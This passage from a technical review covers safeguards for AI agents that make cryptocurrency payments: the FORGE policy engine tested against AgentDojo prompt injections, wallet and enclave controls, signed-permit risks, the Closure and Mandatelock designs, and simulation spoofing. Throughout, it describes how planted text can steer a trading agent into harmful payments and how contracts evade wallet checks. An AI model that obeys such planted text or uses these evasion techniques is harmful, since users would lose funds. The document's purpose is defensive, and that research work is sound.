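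Physical attacks on a secure enclave require access to the machine and, as Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes, control of its operating system. *TEE Anchor* therefore considers guarded data centres more resistant. An operator who hosts the enclave on its own premises has both kinds of access, so an enclave can restrain a dishonest operator only if somebody else hosts it. Attestation alone can't prove where the enclave is hosted, because a forged report looks the same as one from a guarded data centre. *TEE-based Encumbered Wallets* recommends splitting the key between several parties, so that breaking into one enclave doesn't expose the whole key.

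### Rules that depend on earlier events

Whether a payment is safe can depend on what the agent did before it. A transfer to a new address is probably fine if the user typed that address, but dangerous if the agent found it in a token's description. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a policy engine that can tell these cases apart.

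FORGE records messages, tool calls and results, and links each one to the earlier events that may have influenced it. Its rules are in Datalog, a logic language for querying databases. Two rules for the running example could be:

*Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), Tainted(f).*

*Deny(a) :- Payment(a), Tainted(a), not RecipientNamedByUser(a).*

The sign ":-" means "if". Once FORGE has marked a stranger's text as tainted, the first rule also marks everything that depends on that text, through any number of steps. The second rule blocks a tainted payment unless the user named the recipient. FORGE evaluates the rules before each payment. In one test with 32 agents, this took a median of 0.19 milliseconds on the server.

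FORGE guarantees that an action denied by the rules never runs, provided that every relevant action passes through FORGE and the recorded facts are accurate. The rules must also match what the user meant. A language model can translate plain English into Datalog, but Palumbo and colleagues don't guarantee that the translation is correct.

The tests of FORGE used AgentDojo, a benchmark that places hostile instructions in banking, travel and office tasks. All the agents used GPT-4o, and the software repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results.

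| Added protection | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| A list of tools chosen by a model | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| FORGE, blocking consequential actions after any untrusted text | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| FORGE, checking where each action and its target came from | 0.9% | 62.5% |

A trading agent reads strangers' text almost constantly, so the policy that allowed the fewest attacks would block most of its trades. The more precise policy stopped nearly as many attacks and let the agent complete almost twice as many tasks, but the agent still failed a quarter of those it could do without protection. The effect on task completion depends on the type of work. In simulated airline customer service, FORGE raised the success rate from 74.7 to 81.5 per cent, with the largest gains on tasks where it had blocked an action.

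FORGE protects against a manipulated model, but its operator can remove it. Moving FORGE to a wallet service would only partly solve this problem, because the service sees payment requests but depends on the operator to report what the agent read, and a dishonest operator can leave out the hostile text. Rules about the payments themselves are more reliable. For example, a service can make the agent wait 24 hours before paying a new recipient, because the service has its own record of when the user added that recipient.

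### Who can change the rules

In March 2025, a trading bot called AIXBT lost more than 55 ether after an attacker took over its dashboard. *CDP Wallet Policies* (Starr, Dalal and Jayakumaran, 2025) uses the case to argue for Coinbase's wallets, which check transactions against rules when signing them. Such rules would have stopped the theft only if the attacker couldn't edit them from the dashboard.

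The main objection to wallet services is that a limit that binds the model may not bind the operator. Companies often respond by requiring several administrators to approve a change. Fireblocks says this limits the damage from one malicious administrator. But if the administrators all work for the operator, the requirement only protects the operator from its own staff, and the user is still exposed to the operator. Ripple's *Manage policies* also warns that an update can change the rule that governs later updates, so approvers who accept one bad change may lose the ability to block later ones.

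Giving the user sole control of the rules stops the operator from changing them, but the wallet service can still release new code that ignores them. Attestation can reveal that change only if the user's software checks every release.

Still, services can do several things that contracts do badly or not at all. A service can change its rules more quickly, so it could block an exchange within minutes of a hack. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) adds that on-chain rules can be rigid, expensive and too public for institutions. For instance, a thief who can read a cap can keep each theft just below it. Services can also restore access for a user who has lost a key, although anyone with that power could misuse it.

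Some rules need information that a contract doesn't have, such as which website requested a payment or which computer sent the request. A contract also can't stop an ordinary account from signing a message off-chain, but a service that holds the key can refuse to sign it.

These are strong reasons to use a service, but they rarely justify giving up the contract's cap. Gong proposes using both, though without testing the design. In this design, fixed limits, such as spending caps, permitted assets, approved recipients and time windows, should be as close to the wallet as possible, so that they hold even if the software directing the agent misbehaves. Judgements, such as whether a permitted recipient is also appropriate, should stay off-chain, with logs, warning thresholds and a person to consult.

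In the running example, the smart account would enforce the daily cap and the 300 USDC reserve, and restrict the agent to the two tokens and the recipient. The service would hold the session key and refuse trades that look wrong, such as those at a price that differs from other markets. The service could then restrict the agent further but couldn't loosen the account's limits. If the service failed completely, the daily cap would still hold, and if it closed, the user would still have the main key. Some products don't allow this combination. For example, Fireblocks' x402 agent can't pay through ERC-7710 delegations because Fireblocks can't sign them.

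The table shows whom the user has to trust for the daily cap to hold. In the contract column, only the user can change the rules or the code, and the operator's server holds only a session key.

| Failure | Account contract | Wallet service | Enclave that holds the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model makes a mistake | The account's developers | The service, to check every kind of request | The chip maker and the developers of the enclave's code |
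| Planted text steers the model | The account's developers and any exchange with an allowance | The service, and whoever keeps the agent away from the codes that confirm rule changes | The chip maker and the developers, to keep the agent from changing the rules |
| The operator is careless | The account's developers, since the operator can't loosen the rules | The service, and everyone who can edit the rules | The chip maker and the developers, and everyone who can edit the rules or install new code |
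| The operator is dishonest | The account's developers, and any exchange with an allowance | The service, provided the operator can't edit the rules | The chip maker, the developers and an independent host, provided the operator can't change the rules or the code |

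## What a signed payment permission really allows

An account contract or a wallet service checks a payment when the account makes it. In many agent payments, however, the wallet signs a message, the agent gives it to a shop, and somebody else submits it to the blockchain seconds or days later, when the wallet can no longer block the payment. The token contract checks only the fields in the message, so any other condition the user wanted depends on the honesty of whoever has a copy.

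Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a coffee subscription from a shop called Bean & Byte, for at most 25 USDC on the Base network, by Friday. This request is the user's mandate. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* uses this purchase to show that a wallet can sign a message with the right shop, amount, token and date and still grant far more than the user approved.

### Mandates in AP2

The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is a standard format for mandates. Google announced it in September 2025 with more than sixty partners, including Mastercard, PayPal and Coinbase, according to *The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*.

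The agent drafts the mandate, and the user views and signs it on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model may run. In AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a user who is present approves the exact purchase, while a user who will be away signs an "open" mandate containing limits and the agent's public key. The agent later signs a "closed" mandate for one purchase. The companies handling the payment compare it with the limits, using ordinary code as AP2 requires.

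For a card payment, the company that supplies the card details can check the AP2 mandate before releasing details that work only for that purchase. On a public blockchain, the token contract makes the transfer and has no function for checking the mandate.

Somebody also has to translate the mandate into the blockchain's terms. AP2's *Payment Mandate* identifies the shop by an ID, a name and an optional website, and gives the amount in cents. A wallet needs a recipient address, a token contract and an amount in the token's smallest unit. The coffee's $25 price is 2,500 in AP2 and 25,000,000 in USDC's units. Mistakes by a factor of 100 are easy to make. AP2's own page defines the top of a price range as a whole number of cents, but gives 100.50 in an example.

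AP2 forbids an agent from presenting another open mandate until it receives a rejection for the previous one, to stop it from approving several purchases under one mandate. A manipulated agent could ignore this rule, so the companies that check mandates need their own record of earlier purchases. AP2's optional budget limit already requires such a record.

### How x402 turns a price into a signature

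x402, the Coinbase protocol behind the Fireblocks payments described earlier, takes its name from the web's status code 402, "Payment Required", which the shop's server sends with its terms. In a sample reply in x402's *Payment Schemes*, the terms include the network, the token contract, the shop's address, a timeout of 60 seconds and an amount of 1,000 units, or 0.001 USDC.

The agent's wallet signs a payment that matches these terms. The facilitator that submits it never holds the money, as Cloudflare explains. The agent signs for the advertised price under x402's "exact" scheme, or for a maximum under "upto", where the shop charges for actual use.

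In an "upto" payment, the payer signs a maximum, and the final charge is set later. Cantina's *Coinbase x402*, a security audit, found that the signature didn't cover the final charge, so an outsider could submit the payment first with a different amount. The auditors rated the problem low-severity, and Coinbase fixed it. In the version that You and colleagues examined, only the facilitator named in the signature can submit the charge, but it can still choose any amount up to the maximum. Someone who signs a maximum of 40 USDC for a coffee costing 25 USDC could therefore be charged all 40.

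### Approvals, permits, Permit2 and ERC-3009

An ERC-20 approval creates an allowance, and the spender can send the money it withdraws to any address.

A permit grants the same allowance through a signed message, so the user doesn't need ether for the fee. *ERC-2612* (Lundfall, 2020) specifies that the message contains the owner, the spender, the amount, a counter to prevent replays and a deadline, and that anyone may submit it. The token contract accepts the permit only until the deadline, but once it does, the spender has an ordinary allowance with no end date. *ERC-2612* also mentions a token called Stake, whose version does stop withdrawals after the deadline. Whether withdrawals stop therefore depends on the token's code, and a user whose wallet shows only "deadline: Friday" can't tell whether the spender could still withdraw funds after Friday.

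Permit2 is a shared contract from Uniswap, the developer of a large exchange. The user approves Permit2 once, usually for an unlimited amount, and Permit2 then moves tokens as the user's later signatures allow. A signature can create an allowance that expires or authorise a single transfer. Either way, the spender chooses the recipient. To prevent this, a developer can add a "witness", which is extra data that the signature covers, such as the address of the shop being paid.

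Permit2 checks that the signature covers the witness, but the spender contract has to send the money to the shop's address in the witness. x402's contract does this. You et al. built a look-alike contract that accepted the same kind of message but ignored the shop's address and sent the money elsewhere.

An ERC-3009 authorisation creates no allowance. *ERC-3009* (Kim, Britz and Knott, 2020) defines a message with a payer, a recipient, an amount, a start time, an end time and a single-use random number. The token contract makes that one transfer within those times, and the payer can cancel it beforehand if the token supports cancellation, which is optional in the standard. USDC supports both permits and ERC-3009. According to x402's *Exact*, x402 uses ERC-3009 by default where the token supports it and can use Permit2 for other tokens.

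Payments made under any of these signed messages bypass a daily cap that counts only the account's own calls, as withdrawals under an allowance do. For an ordinary account, a signature from its private key is enough to authorize such a payment. A smart account's own code can determine which signatures are valid, so it should reject permits signed with the agent's session key.

### What the coffee permit leaves behind

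Suppose the wallet signs a permit with the shop's address as spender, an amount of 25 USDC and a deadline of Friday, all of which match the mandate. The shop submits the permit on Wednesday, which gives it an allowance of 25 USDC but doesn't move any USDC. The allowance remains after Friday. A month later, a thief steals the shop's private key, uses it to call "transferFrom" and sends the user's 25 USDC to the thief's address.

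You et al. carried out this attack on a local test blockchain. The mandate covered 285.09 USDC and expired after 46.4 hours, and the permit had to be submitted within 30.8 hours of signing. The simulated attacker submitted the permit immediately, waited until 30 days after the mandate had expired, and then took the full amount.

### Authority closure

A safe object must rule out every such attack, including those nobody has thought of. You and colleagues therefore consider sequences of transfers, in which each transfer has a network, a token, a recipient, an amount and a time. Let *σ* be the signed object and *Auth(σ)* the set of every sequence that somebody holding it could cause. They call this set the object's authority closure. Let *Allowed(M)* be the set of sequences that the user's mandate *M* permits. The object respects the mandate if

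*Auth(σ)* ⊆ *Allowed(M)*,

which means that every sequence in the first set is also in the second. The definition uses sequences because two payments of 25 USDC can each look acceptable and still break a limit of 25 USDC together. It also assumes the worst about the agent, the shop, the facilitator and any spender. They may all work together, split the amount, wait, or submit the same object again.

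Nobody can list all these sequences one by one. You and colleagues wrote a program called Closure that instead works out an object's outer limits: its network and token, the set *R* of possible recipients, the largest total *A*, and the first and last times *f* and *l* at which money can move. If the mandate allows recipients *Y*, a total of *κ* and times from *t*₀ to *t*₁, Closure accepts the object only if the network and token match and

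*R* ⊆ *Y*, *A* ≤ *κ*, *t*₀ ≤ *f* and *l* ≤ *t*₁.

The table applies the rule to the coffee purchase. Each object is for 25 USDC, and any date in it falls within the mandate.

| What the wallet signs | Who can receive the money | When the money can move | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERC-20 approval for the shop | Anyone | Any time until the user revokes it | No |
| Permit for the shop | Anyone | Any time until the user revokes it | No |
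| Permit2 allowance for the shop | Anyone | Until the expiry date | No |
| Single Permit2 transfer with the shop as spender | Anyone | Until the deadline | No |
| Single Permit2 transfer through x402's contract | The shop | Until the deadline | Yes |
| ERC-3009 authorisation to the shop | The shop | Between the start and end times | Yes |

You et al. prove that no choice of amounts, addresses or dates can make the four rejected types acceptable, so a wallet can protect the user only by refusing to sign them. An approval for Permit2 itself is an exception, because Permit2 requires another signature before it moves any tokens. An ERC-7710 delegation can pass if its caveats fix the recipient, the total and the time.

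The strict rule treats the shop as a possible thief, which may seem harsh when the user has chosen to pay it. If the user trusts the shop to choose where its payment goes, a Permit2 object that names the shop as spender can be accepted. Approvals and permits still fail, because someone else could get the shop's key long after the purchase.

### Where the usual checks fall short

Wallets and payment software often compare the visible fields with the purchase. Every field in the coffee permit matches, but this check doesn't cover what the token contract will later allow.

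An x402 facilitator checks the signed payment against the shop's requirements, but it never receives the user's mandate. The check protects the shop against underpayment. However, if a dishonest shop demands 250 USDC or substitutes another address, the signed payment will still match.

Simulating the permit shows no change in the user's balance because the loss comes later. Simulating a delegation can show one correct payment even if the delegation also allows a second. x402's *Scheme*, a specification for Ethereum-compatible networks, has facilitators check delegations entirely by simulation. A successful simulation is reasonable evidence that the shop will receive this payment, but it doesn't limit what else the delegation allows.

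To measure these weaknesses, You and colleagues generated 2,130 signed objects, some correct and others with deliberate faults. One fault was a false address with the same first and last four digits as the shop's. Software tried 62,979 attack sequences of up to eight steps, such as waiting, replaying the object or spending an allowance. At least one attack moved money outside the mandate for 1,680 of the 2,130 objects.

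| Check | Violating objects it accepted |
|---|---|
| One simulation | 840 of 1,680 |
| Simulation plus a search for leftover allowances | 630 of 1,680 |
| Matching payee, amount, token and network | 570 of 1,680 |
| The same fields plus the expiry date | 295 of 1,680 |
| Allowlist of addresses, with matching amount, token and network | 646 of 1,680 |
| x402's check against honest requirements | 120 of 780 |
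| x402's check against requirements the shop wrote | 690 of 780 |
| Closure | 0 of 1,680 |

The x402 rows cover only the types of object to which that check applies. Closure also accepted all 450 objects that complied with their mandates, while the allowlist rejected 108 of them.

Even together, the field check with expiry and the address allowlist missed 265 violating objects. Of these, 90 were permits and Permit2 objects like the coffee permit, and 30 were pairs of authorisations for a single payment, which software could create by retrying after a timeout. These 120 could clearly cost a user money. The other 145 were milder, since 90 only allowed a payment too early and 55 exceeded the cap by a few of the token's smallest units.

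An unlimited allowance can cost far more than the purchase. In a separate run on the main test network, with 2,000 USDC in the wallet, the 90 unlimited allowances led to losses of $180,000, an average of $2,000 each, although no mandate allowed more than $500.

### How far to trust Closure's perfect score

The researchers wrote both the checker and most of the attacks, so a blind spot could affect both. To address this, they had a separate tool generate its own attack sequences. It found violations in 49 of 56 sampled violating objects and in none of the objects Closure had accepted. Exposing the other seven required exact timing, an exact amount or a particular order of steps. The researchers also created the objects, so the results don't show how often real agents or shops produce faulty ones.

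A smaller test used x402's client software. A buyer authorised up to 25 USDC for one shop, and a payment of 25 USDC went through. The Closure check then refused a request for 26 USDC, although the client's limit was 40 USDC and the buyer still had 75 USDC. The median decision took at most 12 millionths of a second for every type of object, so speed is no reason to leave the check out.

Closure's guarantee depends on several things outside its code. The wallet must hold a correct translation of the mandate. If the wallet's directory lists a thief's address for Bean & Byte, Closure will accept a payment to the thief. The token contracts, Permit2 and the settlement contracts must also behave as their published code specifies.

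Closure keeps a list of contracts whose behaviour it can assess and rejects objects that rely on others. A missing entry can therefore make the wallet less useful but not less safe. An old entry could make it less safe if the listed contract is upgradeable and its owner changes the code, because Closure could then accept a dangerous object. So the argument by You et al. that an outdated list never makes the wallet less safe holds only for missing entries.

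The guarantee also excludes allowances the user granted earlier, except those to Permit2, and assumes that ordinary transfers settle at once. Because a transfer can wait in the queue past Friday, You et al. advise wallets to refuse ordinary transfers when the mandate has a deadline. Closure can check two authorisations together if it receives both. If the agent requests a second one after a timeout, each may pass when checked separately, so the wallet also has to reserve the first 25 USDC against the mandate.

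Closure protects the user from a mistaken or manipulated agent only if every signature goes through it. Like any policy engine, it restrains a dishonest operator only if it runs in the user's own wallet or in a signing service whose rules the operator can't change.

### Who may submit the payment, and for which order

An ERC-3009 authorisation can satisfy Closure's rule, but the rule doesn't cover who submits the payment or which order it pays for. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) covers both, and defines the authority gap as everything a holder of the signed object could cause that the mandate doesn't allow.

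They compared 12 ways of authorising a payment against nine kinds of constraint. The table shows five of the 12.

| Constraint | Unlimited approval | Permit | Single Permit2 transfer | ERC-3009 as x402 uses it | Mandatelock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the shop receives money | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| No transfer exceeds the price | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The total stays within the price | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
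| No transfer after the deadline | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Only the chosen party can submit | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The payment counts for one order only | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| The payment works on one network only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nothing remains to spend afterwards | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The user can revoke it before payment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

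A revocation works only if it reaches the blockchain before the payment does. Mandatelock is the researchers' own design, described below.

You et al. first derived the expected results from the specifications and code. They then attacked 106 of the 108 combinations with 300 random mandates each, using local copies of contract code from Base. The other two needed no test. All 31,800 trials matched the predictions, but the 300 trials in each combination always had the same outcome, so the evidence amounts to 106 checks of how the contracts behave.

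Satisfying all nine constraints doesn't guarantee an exact match with the mandate. For example, if the mandate is for a single payment of 10 USDC, an allowance of 10 USDC also lets the spender make two withdrawals of 5 USDC, which stay within both the price and the total.

### What real payments on Base leave open

A study by You and colleagues also sampled 26,653 USDC authorisations that people or their agents used on Base between May and November 2026. In 98.7 per cent of cases, anyone holding the signature could have submitted the authorisation. Registered x402 facilitators submitted nearly all of the authorisations the researchers could decode.

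The danger is smaller than this figure suggests, because the authorisation fixes the shop and the amount. A stranger who copies the coffee authorisation can only send Bean & Byte its 25 USDC. But if the stranger submits it before the facilitator does, the facilitator's attempt fails and the shop may refuse to deliver. Anyone holding the authorisation can also delay the payment. At payment, the median authorisation had 296 seconds left before expiry, and 0.6 per cent had more than 30 days.

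When several purchases cost the same, a shop needs to know which order each payment is for. Suppose two people each order a coffee subscription for 25 USDC and the shop checks only that 25 USDC arrived. The second buyer can point to the first buyer's payment and receive a subscription without paying. The shop can prevent this by recording which authorisation belongs to which order. To see how often payments look alike, You and colleagues examined 20-second slices of the sample. In 40.1 per cent of cases, another authorisation in the same slice had the same payer, recipient and amount, and an overlapping validity period.

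The sample shows exposure to thefts and mix-ups, but the researchers didn't look for actual cases. Among the authorisations they could decode, the median payment was about half a cent, and 99 per cent were below one dollar.

### Mandatelock and what the wallet displays

Part of the fix needs no new smart contract. Each ERC-3009 payment includes a nonce, a number that can be used only once, to prevent replays. x402's clients choose it at random, but ERC-3009 accepts any unused number, so the wallet can instead use a hash of the purchase terms, including the order. The shop recomputes the hash from its own quote and accepts the payment only if the two match. In the trials, this reduced successful order swaps from 300 out of 300 to none and used the same amount of gas.

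Restricting who can submit a signed payment is harder. ERC-3009 has a second function, `receiveWithAuthorization`, which works only if the named recipient calls it. Kim and colleagues recommend it for payments into contracts, because an attacker could otherwise copy the signature and make the transfer without running the rest of the contract's code. But a shop with an ordinary account would have to submit the payment itself, and x402 relies on facilitators to do that. A contract therefore has to sit between the shop and the facilitator.

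1. The wallet's software shows the user the mandate and hashes its terms together with the network and Mandatelock's address. It uses the hash as the one-time number and names Mandatelock as the recipient.
2. The facilitator sends the signature and the terms to Mandatelock.
3. Mandatelock checks the token, the caller and the time, and recomputes the hash. If the facilitator has changed any term, the hash differs and the token contract rejects the signature.
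4. Mandatelock receives the 25 USDC and forwards it to the shop in the same transaction, and it records the order number.
5. The shop recomputes the hash from its own quote before it delivers.

You et al. tested Mandatelock with 12,000 payment attempts. It rejected all 10,800 with an altered mandate. Of the 1,200 with the correct terms, it accepted the 233 that also had a permitted caller and time. Their proof that the design closes the gap covers only ordinary accounts without contract code. It doesn't apply to the smart account in the trading example, but caveats on a delegation can express the same constraints there.

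Mandatelock used 98,084 units of gas, 25 per cent more than an ERC-3009 transfer that only the recipient can submit. At the prices the researchers used, the difference was 0.018 cents, which the facilitator pays. The Commerce Payments Protocol, a Coinbase system already in use, accounted for 0.5 per cent of the sampled authorisations. It combines the same two protections and also supports refunds, but used 151,358 units of gas.

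The greater drawback is that the wallet may not show the user which shop is being paid. In a test, MetaMask showed the shop's address as the recipient of a direct payment, but showed Mandatelock's address when the payment went through Mandatelock. Changing the order changed only the long one-time number on the screen. A dishonest operator that supplies the signing request could therefore put its own address in the hidden terms, and the user would see the same recipient and amount. Mandatelock is safe only with a wallet that computes the hash itself and shows the user the real shop.

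The hash without the extra contract is probably the better choice for half-cent payments until wallets can do this. The shop's address stays visible, the shop can tell orders apart, and a stranger with a copy of the signature can still only pay the shop early or late.

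## Checking what a transaction does before and while it executes

The checks on a signed payment cover who receives the money, how much and when. A swap also needs a check that the account gets something of similar value back. A swap of 100 USDC counts the same toward the daily cap whether the account receives 99 RED or none.

On 12 March 2026, a user of the lending service Aave, a person rather than an agent, swapped $50.4 million of one token for about $36,000 of another. The Block's *Aave and CoW Swap publish dueling post-mortems after $50 million DeFi swap* (2026) reports that the order went through CoW Swap, an exchange where outside firms compete to fill orders. The best offers would have returned $5 million to $6 million, but CoW Swap's software rejected them because they needed more gas than an outdated ceiling allowed. The only offer that passed was for about 329 AAVE tokens, and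 the software used it to set the order's minimum price. A firm with a better route then won two auctions but never submitted the trade, so a worse bid filled the order. Aave had shown a warning of a 99.9 per cent price impact, and the user had ticked a box to accept it.

The contracts were genuine, and the user owned the money and had approved the trade. An allowlist containing CoW Swap and both tokens would have allowed it. An agent could make the same trade by mistake, and an attacker who steers an agent could arrange to be the counterparty.

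### Four common checks

An allowlist keeps the agent away from exchanges nobody has vetted, including fake ones. It doesn't check the price, and it stops protecting the user if the owner of a listed contract replaces its code.

A minimum-output setting, like the 98 RED in the earlier examples, does concern the price. Software usually sets the minimum by taking a quote and subtracting a tolerance for price changes, called slippage. With a quote of 99 RED and a tolerance of 1 per cent, the minimum is about 98 RED. This protects the user from price changes after the quote, but not from a bad quote. In the Aave swap, the tolerance was 1.21 per cent, and according to DeFi Rate's *A $50M Lesson*, the user received 0.7 per cent more than the terms they had accepted. The agent also often chooses the minimum itself, so a manipulated agent can set it to zero.

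Aave has since begun blocking swaps with a price impact above 25 per cent unless the user turns the protection off. This would have stopped the March trade, but the limit is loose for an agent, because five swaps in a row that each lose just under 25 per cent leave about a quarter of the money.

A simulation on a copy of the blockchain exposes an exchange that quotes 99 RED and delivers one, provided that the contract behaves the same way in the simulation as on the real chain. *WalletProbe* (2025), a study of browser wallets, explains how a contract can detect a simulation. The wallets MetaMask and Rabby set the gas price to zero in their simulations, so a contract could pay the user when the gas price is zero and take the user's tokens otherwise. The study found 26 contracts, deployed between January and November 2024, that branched on whether the gas price was zero before moving money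 or calling other contracts. After the researchers reported the problem, both wallets stopped displaying simulation results for such contracts.

A second language model can also review the transaction. *DeepTx* (Liu, Li and Li, 2025) gave several models the transaction's simulated effects, the code of the website that requested it, and lists of known scams. If their answers differed, the software gave each model the others' answers and had it answer again. After three rounds, it took a vote weighted by the models' stated confidence. The system flagged 89 per cent of phishing transactions, but only 22 per cent when the models had just the simulated effects. Both percentages are very rough because the test used only 12 phishing transactions and 2 harmless ones.

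*Auditable LLM Arbiter for DeFi Security* (Yao, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) splits the review between ordinary code and a language model. Suppose a user wants at least 0.50 WETH (ether in token form) for 1,500 USDC, but the transaction sets the minimum at 0.48. Code catches this reliably, while language models often mishandle numbers and invent technical facts. The model judges what code can't easily compare, such as whether the trade fits the user's stated attitude to risk. On 18,000 pairs of requests and transactions, the combination did better than rules or a model alone. However, Yao and colleagues made each of the 13,500 faulty pairs by changing a single property, and a real attacker could change several at once.

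### State drift

Simulations and reviews check a transaction before it executes. Let *x*₀ be the state of the blockchain at the time of the check, *x*₁ the state when the transaction executes, and *E*(*t*, *x*) the effects of transaction *t* in state *x*. The check provides evidence about *E*(*t*, *x*₀), but the actual effects on the user are *E*(*t*, *x*₁). State drift is the change from *x*₀ to *x*₁.

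Ordinary trading causes drift constantly, and attackers can cause it deliberately. Scam Sniffer's *Transaction Simulation Spoofing* describes a phishing site that offered a small payment of ether. The victim's wallet simulated the transaction and correctly showed a tiny gain. The attackers then changed the contract's stored data, and about 30 seconds later the victim signed. The contract took 143.45 ether, worth about $461,000. A sandwich attack also relies on drift, because the attacker's purchase changes the price after the check. All ten wallet extensions with a simulator in *WalletProbe* were vulnerable to this, because they simulate one transaction at a time and can't predict which others will run first.

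*EVM Workloads in the Wild* (Heimbach and Babel, 2026) measured drift by rerunning real transactions from September 2025 on slightly older states of the chain. It compared the values written to the same places in contract storage. For decentralised finance on Base, 63.8 per cent of the values matched when the older state was the end of the previous block, and 43.3 per cent matched when it was five blocks before that, or about 10 seconds. The figures for Ethereum were 68.1 and 51.8 per cent, although five blocks there take about a minute.

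Most of these differences probably hurt nobody, because any earlier trade in a pool changes the reserves that the next one writes. A simulation of a swap is rarely exact, but the figures don't measure how often the user ends up worse off. *Becoming Immutable* (2025) comes closer to measuring this by comparing the rival blocks that Ethereum's block builders propose. Of 717 user swaps, 4.7 per cent failed in at least one of the blocks in which they appeared, for example because the price had fallen below the user's minimum.

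### Post-conditions in use today

A post-condition deals with drift because it is checked during execution. It specifies what must be true when the transaction ends, and if it isn't met, the transaction has no effect except its fee. For example, a swap's minimum output is a post-condition on the amount of one token received.

The Stacks blockchain has post-conditions built into its protocol. In an example from its documentation, a website asks for a donation of 5 STX, the network's currency, but the contract tries to take 100. The signed transaction includes the condition that exactly 5 STX leave the account, so the network cancels it. By default, the network also cancels any transaction that moves an asset the conditions don't mention. The conditions cover only who sends an asset and how much, not who owns it at the end. A user could require the exchange to send 98 RED, but couldn't require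 that the RED end up in the user's account.

MetaMask offers something similar on Ethereum and compatible networks. According to its *What are transaction simulations?*, a smart account can enforce the simulated result on the blockchain by cancelling the transaction if the actual result differs. The browser extension does this by default when a smart account interacts with a contract outside MetaMask's trusted set. This stops contracts that do harm only outside a simulation, and it would have stopped the phishing site that changed its contract's data. It would not stop a terrible trade that the simulation had shown accurately.

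A balance check can also mislead if other code changes the balance while the transaction is running. In their audit of MetaMask's caveat contracts, Yang and Kravchenko warn about re-entrancy, where an outside contract starts a new chain of calls before the first has finished. Suppose a swap must raise the account's RED balance by 49. A hostile exchange could deliver nothing and instead trigger a second permitted swap that delivers 49 RED. Both checks would pass because the balance rose by 49 during each swap, but the account would have paid twice for one delivery.

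### How Proof-Gated Signing works

*Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) combines a simulation, a rule about value and a set of post-conditions. The agent proposes a batch of calls, such as an approval and a swap. A program called the guard holds the signing key and decides whether to sign the batch.

1. The guard takes a snapshot of a local copy of the chain, runs the batch on it, records the effects and restores the snapshot.
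2. The recorded effects include the change in every tracked balance, meaning ether, tokens on the guard's price list and shares in the user's own vaults. They also include payments, remaining allowances and the owners of contracts that belong to the account.
3. The guard refuses the batch if value goes to an ordinary account outside the list of payees or exceeds a payee's cap. It also refuses if an untrusted spender keeps an allowance, if one of the user's contracts changes owner, or if a token without a listed price moves in or out.
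4. A solver searches the permitted price range for any combination of prices at which the batch would break the value rule. If it finds one, the guard refuses and returns those prices to the agent as the reason.
5. The guard turns the simulated effects into post-conditions. The account may not spend more than it did in the simulation, must receive at least 99 per cent of what it received there, and may not lose any asset the batch left alone. Payees must receive their payments, allowances may not exceed their simulated values, and owned contracts must keep their owner.
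6. The solver then searches for any outcome that meets the post-conditions but breaks the value rule. If it finds one, the guard raises the 99 per cent to 100 and tries again, and refuses if that fails too.
7. The guard signs a single call that contains the batch and its post-conditions. The smart account runs the batch, checks every condition, and cancels everything if one fails.

The solver is Z3, a program that determines whether any numbers satisfy a set of formulas. If it establishes that no prices and outcomes break the rule, this proves that all of them comply. Ghosh acknowledges that testing only the extreme prices and outcomes would be enough for this rule. A solver becomes more useful if the user adds requirements that link several assets, such as a minimum total holding of stablecoins.

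The proof holds even if the chain's state changes before the batch runs, because the account runs the batch and checks the result in one transaction. If the batch completes, its result lies within the bounds that the solver examined. Receiving more than the minimum can only reduce the loss. The argument assumes that the agent can't sign without the guard, that the account's code is correct, that the tracked tokens report correct balances, and that true prices lie within the guard's range.

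### The loss rule and the session budget

For each tracked asset *a*, let Δₐ be the change in the account's balance, which is negative if the balance falls. Let *p*ₐ be the asset's price and πₐ the amount that approved payees received as payment. Ghosh defines two sums over all the assets:

*L* = −Σ Δₐ*p*ₐ − Σ πₐ*p*ₐ

*V* = Σ (max(−Δₐ, 0) − πₐ) *p*ₐ

*L* is the unexplained loss, meaning the value that left the account without buying anything or paying anyone on the list. *V* is the value the account gave up, not counting payments. A batch must satisfy

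*L* ≤ *sV* + *f* and *W*spent + *L* ≤ *W*max,

where *s* is the share of *V* that a batch may lose, *f* is a fixed extra amount in dollars, *W*spent is the loss so far in the session, and *W*max is the session's budget. The tests used *s* = 3 per cent, *f* = $25 and *W*max = $5,000, and let each price vary by 0.5 per cent either way.

Suppose the agent swaps 10,000 USDC for WETH worth $9,820. Then *V* is $10,000 and *L* is $180. The rule permits a loss of 0.03 × 10,000 + 25 = $325, so the swap passes.

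It also has to pass at the worst prices in the range. If USDC is worth $1.005 and WETH is 0.5 per cent cheaper, the loss is $10,050 − $9,770.90 = $279.10, which is below the $326.50 permitted at those prices. If the account also received 1 per cent less WETH, the loss would be $376.81, which exceeds that limit. The guard would therefore require the full simulated amount for this swap.

Each such swap adds $180 to the session's loss. After 27 swaps the total is $4,860. A 28th would bring it to $5,040, so the guard blocks it.

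A payment of 1,000 USDC to an approved payee counts as neither loss nor value given up, so *L* and *V* are both zero. If the agent instead pays with 1,000 units of another token, each worth a dollar, whose contract keeps 30 per cent of each transfer as a fee, the payee receives 700 and the missing 300 count as a loss. The rule permits a loss of only 0.03 × 300 + 25 = $34, so the guard blocks the payment.

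Ghosh chose these settings for a test wallet holding about $1.85 million, and they would be far too loose for the running example. On a swap of 100 USDC, the rule allows a loss of $28, so a dishonest pool could take 27 per cent every day. The $5,000 budget is five times the user's balance. Setting *f* to $0.50 and the weekly budget to $20 would suit this user better, although the price of a small token like RED might not stay within half a per cent of the guard's reference.

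### Results on 260 scenarios

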